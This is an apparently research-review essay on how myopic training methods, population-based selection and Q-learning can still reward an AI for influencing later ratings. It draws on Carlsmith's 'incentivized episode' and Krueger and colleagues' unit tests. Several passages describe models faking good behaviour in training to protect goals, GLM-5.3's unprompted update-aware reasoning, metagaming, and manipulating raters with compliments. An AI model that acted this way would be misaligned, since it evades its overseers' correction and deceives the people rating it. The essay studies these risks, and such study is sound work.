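Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) apply a similar argument to language models in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They trained models on made-up definitions marked with random strings. One string marked definitions that agreed with the rest of the training data, and another marked definitions that didn't. In later training, the models absorbed new definitions more fully if these were marked with the first string, so the earlier training had changed how the models learned. The researchers worry that a model could also absorb principles of reasoning from text, such as functional decision theory, which encourages an agent to cooperate with others that reason as it does. A model trained only to predict the next word might then sacrifice accuracy on one example to make later ones more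 predictable, as in the unit tests.

They offer this as a possibility but did not test it. A commenter on the button essay also observes that policy-gradient training would work against such reasoning, because each press earns one point more than refraining.

OpenAI fine-tuned two copies of a language model on matched sets of documents that implied opposite preferences in a grader, then measured how far each copy's behaviour followed the implied preference. This can detect a model that seeks reward by satisfying a grader's preferences, but it doesn't show whether the model would accept a lower score now to change those preferences later.

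*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) treats foresight as a skill to be taught, using a simulated business where good decisions bring benefits later. The researchers fine-tuned one open model on 65,235 actions from 44 highly profitable runs by stronger models. The model became better at predicting such actions, but it never beat the reference run in 24 trials, 17 of which ended early because of errors such as malformed commands. Poor execution can therefore hide what a model has learned about delayed rewards. The unit tests avoid this problem because they are so small.

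Evan Murphy and Megan Kinniment (2022) tested language models directly for non-myopia. They asked models to choose at random between two answers, labelled A and B, one toxic and the other helpful, and measured the probability of each letter as the next word. Across 1,088 prompts, three of four InstructGPT models gave the toxic answer's letter a clearly lower probability, while the corresponding GPT-3 models, which lacked InstructGPT's fine-tuning, showed almost no preference. Because the letter itself is harmless, the researchers at first thought the models were anticipating the toxic text they would have to write next.

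Murphy and Kinniment later realized that a myopic model could do the same if it had learned to avoid any letter next to toxic text in the prompt, so the experiment could not distinguish between the two explanations. It also tested for foresight only within a single reply. They left a test across several episodes for future work, and wrote that a positive result in GPT-3 models would really surprise them.

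## Where an episode ends for the learner

Any test of whether a learner considers effects beyond its episode depends on where the episode ends. Designers usually choose a unit, such as a game of chess or one conversation with a chatbot, and call it the episode. But the label doesn't change how training updates the learner, and training may still favour actions for their effects outside that unit.

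Carlsmith (2023), in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, distinguishes the *intuitive episode* from the *incentivized episode*. The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit that designers choose to call an episode, and they give reward at its end. The incentivized episode is the stretch of time after an action that training directly pressures the model to care about, because what happens in it causally affects the updates. The distinction comes from a longer report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power.

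The incentivized episode can't be longer than the training run, because no update can respond to anything that happens after training ends. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the limit is six months, though the episode may be far shorter. It often matches the unit that designers call an episode, since they tend to pick one that ends with a reward and a reset, and whose actions have no obvious way to affect the next one. Carlsmith warns that designers have to check whether the two match for each training process, rather than assume they do.

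### One point today or ten tomorrow

Carlsmith's test case is a variant of the prisoner's dilemma. Each day an agent either defects, taking 1 point for itself, or cooperates, giving 10 points to the next day's agent. The designers call a day an episode. An agent that always cooperates averages 10 points a day, and one that always defects averages 1. Cooperating again stands for writing a cultivating answer.

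REINFORCE with a discount factor of zero learns to defect, even though agents that cooperate collect more reward overall. A short calculation shows why.

Let q be the probability that the agent cooperates, and let training adjust one number, φ, where q = 1/(1 + e^(−φ)). Raising φ makes cooperation more likely. The REINFORCE rule then changes φ by

- learning rate × (r − b) × (1 − q) if the agent cooperates today;
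- learning rate × (r − b) × (−q) if it defects.

Today's reward r has two parts. One is the inherited amount Z, which is 10 if yesterday's agent cooperated and 0 if it didn't. The other is what the agent takes for itself, which is 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Leave the second part aside for a moment, and average the effect of Z and the baseline b over the two things the agent might do today:

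q × (Z − b)(1 − q) + (1 − q) × (Z − b)(−q) = 0

The two terms cancel for any Z and any constant b. That leaves only the point for defecting, which the agent gets with probability 1 − q. Its average effect on φ is −q(1 − q) times the learning rate. This is negative whenever q is strictly between 0 and 1, so each day's update makes cooperation less likely on average.

The same cancellation holds for a policy with billions of parameters. The probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1, so any shift in the parameters that makes some outputs likelier must make others less likely. In symbols, with π(a) for the probability of output a,

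Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) = ∇ Σ π(a) = ∇1 = 0

A bonus that arrives whatever the agent does today multiplies this zero.

### Are lucky days reinforced?

In a footnote, Carlsmith says he is somewhat confused by this result. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether it has inherited 10 points, and each update is proportional to how far the reward exceeded expectations. A day with an inheritance then goes much better than expected, so it seems training would reinforce the policies that lead to such days, at least at first.

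Carlsmith's numbers give an answer. Let the agent cooperate half the time, so that it expects 5 points from cooperating and 6 from defecting, and let the baseline be the average, 5.5. With a learning rate of 1, the four equally likely cases are:

| Inherited | Choice today | Reward minus baseline | Change in φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Cooperate | +4.5 | +2.25 |
| 10 | Defect | +5.5 | −2.75 |
| 0 | Cooperate | −5.5 | −2.75 |
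| 0 | Defect | −4.5 | +2.25 |

A lucky day reinforces whatever the agent happens to do that day, which may well be defecting. The previous day's cooperation gets no credit for the luck. The average change is −0.25, which equals −q(1 − q) at q = 0.5.

The doubt is harder to dismiss when the agent already cooperates most of the time. At q = 0.9, nine out of ten days bring an inheritance, and the agent cooperates again on nine out of ten of those, so training often reinforces cooperation. But each of these updates has a weight of only 0.1, while the rare defection on a day with an inheritance produces an update of weight 0.9 in the other direction. On average the two cancel, apart from the effect of the extra point for defecting.

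This result holds on average. Two of the four rows in the table raise φ, so an agent can by chance become more cooperative for a while. A very large learning rate could bring its probability of cooperating close to 1, where the average push back toward defection is weak (about −0.01 when q is 0.99). With small steps and long training, the average push should dominate, and the simple REINFORCE learners of Krueger and colleagues almost never cooperated.

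Given this calculation, Carlsmith's definition of the incentivized episode is more useful if a consequence counts only when it changes, on average, how strongly training favours the action that caused it. Read literally, the definition counts any causal effect on a later update. Today's choice changes tomorrow's reward, which enters tomorrow's update, so the incentivized episode would nearly always extend to the end of training. Carlsmith concedes that a precise definition might be tricky and doesn't attempt one.

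### What moves the boundary

The cancellation requires the agent to draw today's action from the same probabilities that the update adjusts. If a program reuses actions from an older version of the policy without correcting for the difference, the small and large pushes no longer balance. Today's action must also be independent of yesterday's, given the parameters and anything the policy observes. Suppose a faulty program used the same random seed every day, so that an agent cooperating today must also have cooperated yesterday. Cooperating would then coincide with a reward of 10 and defecting with a reward of 1, and the same update rule would teach the agent to cooperate.

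The example also assumes that the rater's inherited state adds the same amount to the score of either choice. That state might instead change how she compares two answers. If a week of compliments gives her a taste for them, including compliments may start to raise an answer's own score, and a myopic learner will then include them for the immediate gain. The update still gives no credit for the change in her taste, but the earlier compliments have changed which answer now scores highest.

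Fully resetting the rater and the environment between episodes prevents behaviour in one episode from affecting rewards in later ones. Without a full reset, such influence is possible, but the calculation above shows that this alone doesn't make a myopic policy gradient reinforce it. Designers can also believe in a separation that doesn't exist. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that AI agents supposed to be isolated from one another had shared a message board.

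Computing reward over several sessions lengthens the incentivized episode. Suppose the program credits each action with the average of today's and tomorrow's rewards, perhaps to smooth out noise. Under this rule, cooperating adds 5 to the agent's own credit and defecting adds 0.5, so the agent learns to cooperate. The incentivized episode is now two days long, even if the designers still call a day an episode. If a developer scored each chatbot reply by whether the user came back the following week, the incentivized episode would last a week.

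**A baseline that depends on the action.** A constant baseline doesn't change the average update, but one that varies with today's action does. The baseline is often the mean reward of a batch. Suppose the batch covers five consecutive days. Cooperating on the first day gives up 1 point that day and adds 10 the next, so it raises the batch mean by 1.8. The program subtracts that mean from the first day's reward, so defecting, which was better by 1 under a constant baseline, is now better by 2.8. The update now depends on the next day's reward, but in a way that discourages cooperation. Other baselines can bias the update the opposite way, and if one subtracts over a point more after defecting than after cooperating, the agent will learn to cooperate.

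Language models first learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in existing text. Carlsmith points out that this training can reward a transformer, the standard design, for preparing beyond the next token, so each prediction shouldn't be treated as a separate episode. When a transformer processes a text, later positions can use the internal results computed at earlier ones. Errors on later tokens therefore also adjust the earlier computation, and training favours computing things early that will be useful several tokens later. This preparation affects only the model's internal work. The text is fixed during this stage, so the model can't make later tokens easier to predict by choosing a different token now.

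Outer loops, which select between whole learners, can also move the boundary, and so can replacing the policy gradient with Q-learning.

### A recommender that only looks myopic

Even designers who know their update rule may misjudge how far ahead it optimizes. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that chooses one video at a time, picking the one with the highest predicted watch time for the user's whole session. They cite YouTube's 2016 system as an example. The recommender seems myopic because it ranks only the next video and does no planning.

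But the operators retrain the predictor on data from the system's own recommendations. An invented example shows the consequence. Each session has two videos. A user who starts with a funny clip watches it for 8 minutes and then watches any other video for 6, for a total of 14. A user who starts with a documentary watches it for 5 minutes, then watches the next video for 14 minutes if it is the sequel or 2 minutes if it is unrelated.

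At first the service recommends at random. Documentary sessions last 5 + 8 = 13 minutes on average, so the predictor ranks the clip higher as an opening. It also learns to follow the documentary with the sequel. Once the service starts recommending the sequel there, documentary sessions last 19 minutes. If the service still opens with the documentary now and then, the next round of retraining will include these longer sessions, and the system will start recommending the documentary first. It then follows a two-step plan, accepting 3 fewer minutes now for 8 more later, even though it only compares single videos.

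Carroll and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a recommender can amount to reinforcement learning. Retraining the predictor on the latest system's data evaluates the current policy, and choosing the top-ranked video improves it. If the predictions are accurate enough, alternating these two steps converges on the best long-run policy for the chosen metric. They conclude that the system's effective horizon may be the longest one among its metrics. By this argument, a service that ranks videos by predicted session time would learn to influence users within a session, and one that ranks them by predicted retention over a month could learn influence that takes weeks.

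Real services only roughly meet the conditions. Long-term effects are hard to predict, audiences change for other reasons, and many services filter and reorder recommendations to add variety. Carroll and colleagues say no one has yet studied how much these factors weaken a recommender's ability to influence people.

They also distinguish two meanings of a two-step horizon. The episode may end after two steps, or the system may look two steps ahead each time it acts in a longer interaction. In their clickbait example, the best policy for a two-step episode saves the clickbait for the last step. A system that replans at every step never reaches a last step, so it always shows news. The kind of horizon can therefore change the system's behaviour, and a developer's report that gives only the length is incomplete.

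### An objection to the concept

Carlsmith describes the incentivized episode as a unit of time such that, by definition, training does not directly pressure the model to care about anything later. The only commenter on the post argues that this idea is confused because no definition could guarantee that. In the commenter's view, a definition can specify which events produce the updates, so "incentivizing episode" would be a better name, but what those updates lead a model to care about is a separate, empirical question.

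The commenter supports this with a deliberately contrived case. Suppose designers want a model to care about events after some date, t, so they reward it when its current behaviour or internal workings suggest that it does. No update depends on anything that happens after t, so Carlsmith's definition implies that training puts no direct pressure on the model to care about that period, even though the designers set up the training to make it care. The commenter thinks the strength of the correlation matters, rather than the directness of the cause. If models that do well within the episode are also more likely to have longer-term goals, training will tend to produce such goals.

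By September 2025 no one had replied, but Carlsmith had anticipated part of the objection in the post. Carlsmith considers a company that rewards a model now for actions that seem likely to bring long-term profit, and accepts that the highest-reward model might be one that really aims at long-term profit. Carlsmith calls it more natural to say that training directly pressures the model towards that goal, but still classes the goal as "beyond-episode" because it reaches further than the consequences that affect the updates. In a footnote, Carlsmith also excludes influence that comes only from a supervisor's predictions of what an action will lead to.

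The commenter seems right that a short incentivized episode doesn't by definition rule out long-term goals. The concept still works for the narrower question of whether a cultivating answer gets credit for the higher marks it brings later, since that question is about cause and effect. A rater's predictions matter to both points. If she gives high marks to answers she expects to make people fonder of the chatbot, even a perfectly myopic learner will learn to make people fonder of it, because the update depends on her forecast of later ratings, though not on the ratings themselves.

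Researchers may be able to settle some of this by measurement. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for quantifying which training pressures make a given trait more common during reinforcement learning, whether or not the designers intended it.

### Models that care about what comes next

A model might develop goals that extend to later episodes even if training never rewarded it for affecting them. If it aimed for high ratings on all its future answers, it could choose to influence its raters so that they rate those answers more highly.

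In a companion section of the same report, Carlsmith considers how such a goal might arise. Goals don't usually come with time limits. If designers give a model five minutes for each mathematics problem, it may learn to want the problem solved, and still want this after time is up. If they train a model to collect gold coins in ten-minute episodes, "get coins" and "get coins in the next ten minutes" could earn the same reward, so training doesn't directly favor the limited version. A model may also measure time differently from its designers, perhaps in tokens or simulated steps, which needn't match the calendar time between episodes.

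Training works against such a goal when pursuing it lowers the model's reward within the episode. A model that spends its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem some day will get a low score. Similarly, a cultivating answer that loses 0.2 of its own mark becomes less likely after each update, whatever the model's reason for writing it. Carlsmith suggests strengthening this pressure by offering a model the chance to give up reward now for more later, and penalising it if it accepts.

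This works best on a model that doesn't yet understand that it is in training. A model that does understand might turn the offer down strategically, because accepting would lead to an update that removes its goal. It would then behave in training like a model with no interest in the future, and the updates would have nothing to correct.

There is now some evidence that language models can reason in the way this would require. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describe transcripts from standard behavioural tests in which GLM-5.3 occasionally considers how its present actions will shape future models. For example, it sometimes reasons that a misaligned action now could be reinforced, making similar actions more likely later. The researchers call this *update-aware reasoning*.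 They had not tried to elicit it, and it appeared in test environments that mention neither training nor future models.

In these examples, GLM-5.3 seems to be protecting goals that it thinks its developers want. Højmark and Newman worry that the same reasoning could help a model keep a bad goal, by behaving well in training so that the updates leave the goal alone. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reward seeking and "metagaming" (reasoning about the test or training set-up itself), both of which the model picked up during reinforcement learning. OpenAI has seen elaborate metagaming in its own models by the end of reinforcement learning for capabilities. The reasoning was sometimes so tangled that its researchers could not easily tell whether a model thought it was in training.

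The transcripts show that a model can consider what happens after its episode ends without being prompted to. But they come from tests of a finished model, so they can't show how often it reasoned like this during training or whether the reasoning altered any update. The model also considers how its behavior will affect later episodes by changing its own parameters, not by changing a rater's beliefs or moods. It could presumably reason about raters too, but training could still correct it if it accepted a lower score now to influence a rater later. Behaving well now to protect a goal doesn't lower the score in the current episode, so that strategy is much harder for training to remove.

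## How population-based training selects for influence on later feedback

Developers often train several versions of a system, compare their results and keep the better ones. The updates to each version are the *inner loop* of training, and the comparison between versions is the *outer loop*. A myopic inner loop doesn't reward an answer for influencing the rater to give higher ratings later. The outer loop can reward this even if no one intends it to, because it selects versions by results that their own earlier outputs helped to produce.

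Krueger and colleagues studied this mainly with population-based training (PBT). *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced PBT as a way to choose *hyperparameters*, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that a developer normally fixes before training. Finding good values usually takes many complete runs, and the best value may change during training. PBT adjusts hyperparameters within a single run by training many learners in parallel and repeatedly copying the successful ones.

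### The algorithm

The version in the unit tests works like this:

1. Start a population of learners, each with its own parameters, hyperparameters and copy of the environment.
2. Train every learner with the inner loop for T steps. T is the *interval*.
3. Score each learner by its performance on the last step of the interval.
4. Overwrite the worst 20 per cent of learners with copies of learners from the best 20 per cent.
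5. Change every learner's hyperparameters slightly at random, then return to step 2.

PBT copies parameters as well as hyperparameters. A learner's parameters hold everything it has learned, including how often it cooperates, so overwriting them once can turn a habitual defector into a habitual cooperator. An outer loop that copied only learning rates could affect cooperation only indirectly. Krueger and colleagues note that PBT also selects many times within one training run, which gives it more control over the outcome than most methods of tuning hyperparameters.

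Suppose a company trains ten chatbots this way, each with its own rater. After T answers, the company compares the latest mark each chatbot received, deletes the two chatbots with the lowest marks, and gives their raters copies of the two with the highest. The raters keep any goodwill from earlier answers. A chatbot that has been complimenting its rater during those T answers therefore has an advantage in this comparison, even if every compliment lowered the mark for the answer that contained it.

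PBT can select learners on a score that differs from the quantity the inner loop optimises. Jaderberg and colleagues present this as a strength of PBT. When they trained translation models, for example, they selected for BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that ordinary training usually can't optimise directly. A developer can therefore choose a myopic update rule and still select learners on a measure that reflects their earlier influence.

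### Results in the unit tests

Adding PBT turned many passes into failures, although Krueger and colleagues left the tasks, rewards and myopic update rules unchanged. In the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next by one point, learners in large populations often came to cooperate more than they defected. In the prediction test, learners raised their guesses for y₂, which increased their error at the current step but reduced it at the next.

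Krueger and colleagues expected more failures with shorter intervals, because the outer loop acts more often. They also expected more failures with larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for PBT to copy. They ran populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners, and the results supported both predictions. PBT produced cooperation only when the population was large enough and the interval was short enough.

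The starting conditions help explain the effect of population size. Each learner starts with a random draw from a normal distribution, which a formula converts into a probability of cooperating. By that formula, the most cooperative learner typically starts with a probability of about 82 per cent in a population of 10, about 92 per cent in one of 100 and about 96 per cent in one of 1,000. The inner loop's average push towards defection is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the probability of cooperating, so it is about a seventh as strong at 96 per cent as at 50 per cent. Highly cooperative learners therefore stay cooperative for longer, and large populations contain more of them.

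The learning rate also affects how quickly a learner stops cooperating. Krueger and colleagues drew the initial rates from between 0.01 and 1. At a rate of 1, the average gradient would take a learner from 50 to 10 per cent cooperation in about 27 steps, but at 0.01 this would take about 2,700. Because PBT copies learning rates along with parameters, copies of a cooperator with a low learning rate will also be slow to unlearn cooperation.

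These intervals are much shorter than the ones Jaderberg and colleagues used for PBT. They trained video game agents for 1 million to 10 million steps before each selection, and translation models for 2,000. They also scored the game agents on their last ten episodes, which is less noisy than scoring them on a single step. The unit tests therefore show what PBT can do under favourable conditions, and a developer could run PBT for years without meeting them.

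### Failure with an interval of one step

Krueger and colleagues saw PBT fail even at T = 1, where it scores a single step and selects immediately. A longer view than the inner loop's therefore cannot explain all of these failures, though PBT does take one at longer intervals. With an interval of ten steps, for example, nine earlier moves have had time to affect the learner's situation before PBT scores the tenth.

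They suggest that PBT also exploits a correlation between a learner's policy and the state it inherits. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated one step ago, and so is more likely to receive the extra point. Cooperators therefore tend to have higher scores, and PBT can copy them without tracing the extra point to the earlier move.

To separate this from the effect of a longer time horizon, another experiment replaced PBT with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to adjust a learner's parameters to increase the total reward over the last T steps. This outer loop also produced cooperation, but only when T was greater than 1. Q-learning, by contrast, sometimes failed without an outer loop, through correlation alone.

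A short calculation shows why the interval matters so much to REINFORCE. Hold the policy fixed for T steps. Each cooperative move costs half a point, and each one except the last brings back a full point within the interval. Switching from constant defection to constant cooperation therefore changes the total by

(T − 1) − T/2 = (T − 2)/2

At T = 1 this change is −1/2, so the outer loop adds a second push towards defection. In the experiment, learners did defect sooner with this outer loop at T = 1 than with no outer loop. The change is zero at T = 2 and +4 at T = 10, so by this calculation an outer loop of this kind should need at least three steps to favour cooperation.

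At T = 1, the inherited point has no effect on REINFORCE on average, as in Carlsmith's example of daily rewards. But PBT compares different learners, which have inherited different states partly because of how they behaved before.

### One defector among five cooperators

Krueger and colleagues illustrate the case of T = 1 with five learners that have no inner loop and always make the same move unless PBT overwrites them. All five have been cooperating and scoring 0 when learner 1 switches to defecting. After each step, PBT overwrites the lowest scorer with a copy of the highest. It leaves the environment in place, so the copy inherits the last move of the learner it replaced.

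The paper gives the first two steps of its example and states that the cycle then repeats, but working through the example by hand shows that the cycle ends. In the table, C means cooperate, D means defect, and the learners are listed in order from 1 to 5.

| Step | Moves | Scores | What PBT does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D C C C C | ½, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Copies 1 over 2, adding a defector |
| 2 | D D C C C | −½, ½, 0, 0, 0 | Copies 2 over 1; both already defect |
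| 3 | D D C C C | −½, −½, 0, 0, 0 | Copies 3 over 1, removing a defector |
| 4 | C D C C C | −1, −½, 0, 0, 0 | Copies 3 over 1; both already cooperate |
| 5 | C D C C C | 0, −½, 0, 0, 0 | Copies 3 over 2, removing the last defector |
| 6 | C C C C C | 0, −1, 0, 0, 0 | Copies 3 over 2; both already cooperate |
| 7 | C C C C C | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Changes nothing |

Several steps contain ties, but breaking them differently would change only which learners defect, not how many. The number of defectors never rises above two. A defector scores well for one step because it collects the point left by an earlier cooperative move, and its copy does the same in the place it takes over. After that, their own earlier defections lower their scores below those of the cooperators. The sequence would start again only if another learner switched to defecting. This supports the paper's claim that PBT can sustain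 cooperation better than an endless cycle would.

If all five learners start as defectors and one switches to cooperating, it scores −1 on its first step, the lowest score in the population, and PBT immediately overwrites it. If two switch together, PBT can overwrite only one of them. On the next step, the survivor benefits from its own previous cooperation and scores 0, while established defectors score −½. By step 10, all five cooperate. Cooperation can therefore spread from a small start, but only if a cooperator survives its low-scoring first step. A lone cooperator could also survive by luck, if it began in an environment where the previous move was cooperative.

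### When selection favours cooperation

These examples suggest that the outcome depends on how often a learner inherits the effects of its own behaviour. A simplified calculation, which does not appear in the paper, gives a threshold. Suppose a learner cooperates with probability q. With probability r it inherits a state that its own policy produced, and otherwise it inherits one left by a random member of the population, whose members cooperate with average probability p. Its expected score is then

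rq + (1 − r)p − q/2 − 1/2

The first two terms add up to the chance of inheriting a cooperative move, which is worth one point. The remaining terms are the points lost by cooperating now and the fixed deduction. In a large population, one learner's q barely affects p, so raising q from 0 to 1 changes its score by r − 1/2. Selection on expected scores therefore favours cooperation only if r is greater than 1/2.

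At T = 1, PBT overwrites a fifth of the learners after each step, so about four fifths of them inherit their own last move, and r is about 0.8. At that value, a learner that always cooperates scores 0.3 more on average than one that always defects in the same population. When T is 2 or more, every learner has made at least one move in its current environment before PBT scores it, so r is 1 and the difference is 0.5. Moving learners between environments, as in the remedy Krueger and colleagues propose, lowers r. In the prediction test, the same reasoning gives a threshold of r > 0.25/σ², or 0.25 when σ² is 1.

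The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule in evolutionary biology, which states that selection favours helping another animal when rb > c, where b is the recipient's gain, c is the helper's loss and r is how closely the two are related. Here b is 1 and c is 1/2. The recipient is whichever learner acts next in the same environment, and r measures how much more likely than chance it is to share the helper's policy.

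The calculation seems to contradict the experiments because it leaves out the inner loop, which pushes every learner towards defection at every step. The calculation implies that an interval of ten steps favours cooperation more strongly than an interval of one. But with the longer interval, the inner loop makes ten updates for each selection by the outer loop, and in the experiments this evidently mattered more than the increase in r.

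Comparing average scores also leaves out noise. PBT ranks learners on one actual score each, so the average only roughly predicts which learners rank highest. When r is 1, the highest score goes to a learner that has just cooperated and then defected, and the lowest to one that has done the reverse. Both sequences are most likely for learners that cooperate about half the time. Many of PBT's overwrites therefore replace one such learner with another, with no average effect on cooperation. PBT's effect on cooperation comes from the remaining places in the top and bottom fifths, where steady cooperators, which score 0, rank above steady defectors, which score −½.

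Influence that builds up slowly behaves differently again. In the goodwill example, suppose the carry-over is 0.8 and an outer loop with T = 1 overwrites a random fifth of the chatbots after every answer. Each chatbot then has a four-in-five chance of keeping its rater for the next answer, which has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.8. Multiplying this by the carry-over gives 0.64, just below the two thirds at which cultivation becomes worthwhile. But with T = 10, the outer loop selects on the tenth mark, by which time constant cultivation has become worthwhile. For raters like this, selecting after every answer would be too frequent to favour cultivation, while a very long interval would give the inner loop time to remove it.

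### How strong is an outer loop?

Carlsmith accepts that outer loops can reward behaviour across episodes. In one example, a developer trains 1,000 agents on 100 games of StarCraft each and keeps the one that does best in the last game. If agents could sacrifice earlier games to do better in the last, selection would favour agents that did. But Carlsmith suspects such selection may often be much weaker than gradient descent. Researchers who try many learning algorithms and keep the best also run a kind of outer loop, jokingly called "grad student descent". Carlsmith considers the pressure from this second loop weak enough to ignore when estimating how likely training is to produce a scheming model.

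A good reason to expect this is that choosing one agent out of 1,000 conveys only about as much information as ten yes-or-no answers, and the developer in the example makes the choice only once. Each choice between two chatbot versions in a company's A/B test conveys even less. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts every parameter at every update.

However, gradient descent opposes cultivation only to the extent that cultivation lowers the present reward. If a compliment doesn't lower the mark for its own answer, the inner loop on average neither encourages nor discourages it, and so doesn't counteract even weak selection for it. In the threshold above, a smaller loss of reward also means that a smaller r is enough. Carlsmith's comparison is therefore most reassuring about influence that noticeably lowers the immediate reward. Even then, the prisoner's dilemma shows that selection can outweigh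 gradient descent if the population is large and the outer loop acts often.

### Population methods on language models

Recent work on language models gives some idea of how much an outer loop can achieve at a larger scale. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) report that developers have made little use of PBT in post-training. The researchers trained eight copies of a language model on logic puzzles and used a program to check the answers. With deliberately poor hyperparameters, copies that learned independently averaged 40.87 per cent on test puzzles towards the end of training. Adding selection, with no changes to the hyperparameters, raised the average to 70.07 per cent. With well-chosen hyperparameters, selection added only about two points.

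This is strong evidence that an outer loop can matter for a language model. But most of the gain came from preserving abilities that the inner loop had already taught. The independent learners had improved at first and then deteriorated, and selection replaced deteriorating learners with better ones. In the unit tests, PBT instead has to spread a habit that the inner loop tends to remove. Xu and colleagues also selected cautiously, overwriting a learner only if it was in the bottom quarter and well behind the best. A whole run with eight learners included 82 overwrites.

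Their set-up gave selection little chance to reward influence on later scores. They chose which learners survived by ranking them on a fixed set of validation problems, which no learner could make easier for itself. For some tasks, they brought back training problems that a learner had solved on some attempts and failed on others, so its past results affected its training data but not the validation problems. In the unit tests, PBT instead ranks learners on results from environments that the learners have already changed.

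*Evolution strategies* have no inner loop. The program makes many slightly altered copies of a model, scores each copy, and moves the model's parameters towards the alterations that scored well. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used this method to train all the parameters of language models with up to eight billion parameters, using only 30 copies at a time. On an arithmetic puzzle, a three-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 10 to 60.5 per cent, compared with 32.5 per cent for the best standard reinforcement learning method they tried. Scoring whole models can therefore be an effective way to train them, provided the program does it many times.

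The researchers also rewarded a model for short answers. Reinforcement learning sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless they added a large enough penalty for departing from the original model. Evolution strategies did not, even without a penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that such a trick is harder to learn when the average score over many altered copies of the model has to improve. This may not apply to influence on raters, because a general tendency to be warm might survive small alterations. Both tasks used fixed formulas for rewards, so earlier answers could not affect how later ones were scored. With human raters, much would depend on how raters were assigned to copies. If each copy wrote a long series of answers for one rater, its total score would include the benefits of its earlier compliments. If each copy wrote only one answer, those benefits would go to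 whichever copy the rater saw next.

*PopuLoRA* (Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest match to a rater with a changing state. It trains four "teachers" that write programming problems and four "students" that solve them. Each is a small set of weights added to one shared language model. A teacher gets a higher reward when its student fails more often, as long as the student solves the problem at least once. Every ten steps, the program replaces the lowest-rated quarter of each group with altered or combined copies of the highest-rated members.

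A teacher's feedback comes from its student's failures, and the student learns from each problem, so the problems a teacher sets now affect the feedback on later ones. In principle, a teacher could gain by setting problems from which students learn little. The students' success rate rose and fell during training, which Castanyer and colleagues attribute to an arms race between teachers and students. They also rematched teachers with students at every step, according to their ratings. The benefit of a weakened student would therefore often go to another teacher, which would reduce r. But the ratings build up over many matches, so selection reflects results over a longer period than it would with a single score.

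None of these three groups set out to test whether selection favoured influence on later scores. The teacher and student populations would allow a fairly direct test. Researchers could keep each teacher with the same student throughout one run, change the pairs at random in another, and compare how much the students learn.

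## How Q-learning can favour later reward without looking ahead

Q-learning sometimes fails the prisoner's-dilemma test with a single learner and no outer loop. The failure comes from the correlation between present and past moves, which population-based training can also exploit.

Q-learning keeps an estimate, written Q, of the reward that each action leads to. The estimate normally includes discounted later reward, but with a discount factor of zero it covers only the present step. Krueger and colleagues used a simple version in which Q(cooperate) is the average of the rewards the learner received when cooperating, and Q(defect) is the same average for defecting. The learner takes the action with the higher average on 90 per cent of steps and chooses at random on the other 10 per cent, so that it keeps collecting data on both actions. This rule is called *ε-greedy*, here with ε = 0.1. Half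 of the random choices fall on the favoured action, so the learner takes the other one about 5 per cent of the time.

A chatbot trained this way would keep one average mark for cultivating answers and another for plain ones, and would mostly write whichever type had the higher average.

### What the two averages measure

In the unit test, cooperating scores 0 or −1 and defecting scores ½ or −½, with the higher score in each case following a cooperative move. Averaging over many steps gives

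Q(cooperate) = P(last move cooperate | now cooperate) − 1

Q(defect) = P(last move cooperate | now defect) − ½

If the present move were independent of the previous one, the two probabilities would be equal and defecting would average half a point more than cooperating. Cooperating has the higher average only if the first probability exceeds the second by more than ½. Selection in population-based training had the same threshold for r, the chance that a learner inherits a state its own policy produced, because in both cases cooperating loses half as much reward as an inherited cooperative move adds.

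The probabilities can differ this much because the learner makes its moves in runs of mostly the same move. While cooperating has the higher average, the learner nearly always cooperates, so nearly every move follows a cooperative one. While defecting has the higher average, most moves follow a defection. The learner therefore collects most of its data on cooperating just after it has cooperated, and the inherited point raises the average for cooperating.

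The averages that Krueger and colleagues report fit these formulas:

| | Q(cooperate) | Q(defect) | P(last cooperate, given cooperate) | P(last cooperate, given defect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating runs | −0.07 | −0.07 | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| Defecting runs | −0.92 | −0.45 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

In the cooperating runs, the two probabilities differ by exactly ½, so the averages are equal. These probabilities also give the learner's rate of cooperation, q. Solving q = 0.93q + 0.43(1 − q) gives 86 per cent, which is within the 80 to 90 per cent that Krueger and colleagues observed. In the defecting runs, 5 per cent of defections follow a cooperative move, as expected if the learner cooperates only by random choice.

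### Why the tie can last

A fixed policy could not produce this tie. If the learner always favoured cooperating, a random defection would score ½ about 95 per cent of the time, and defecting would soon have the higher average. The learner would then switch to defecting, but its second and third defections in a row would each score −½, so within a few moves defecting would no longer have the higher average. When the learner returns to cooperating, it scores −1 once and then 0 until it defects again. The probabilities above imply cooperative spells of about 14 moves and defecting spells of just over two.

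The result also depends on how the run begins. Krueger and colleagues gave each learner one artificial memory, in which it defected after a defection and scored −½, and set the starting state as if the previous move had been cooperative. With this start, 10 of 30 learners came to cooperate most of the time and the other 20 learned to defect. Without this kind of start, every learner defected.

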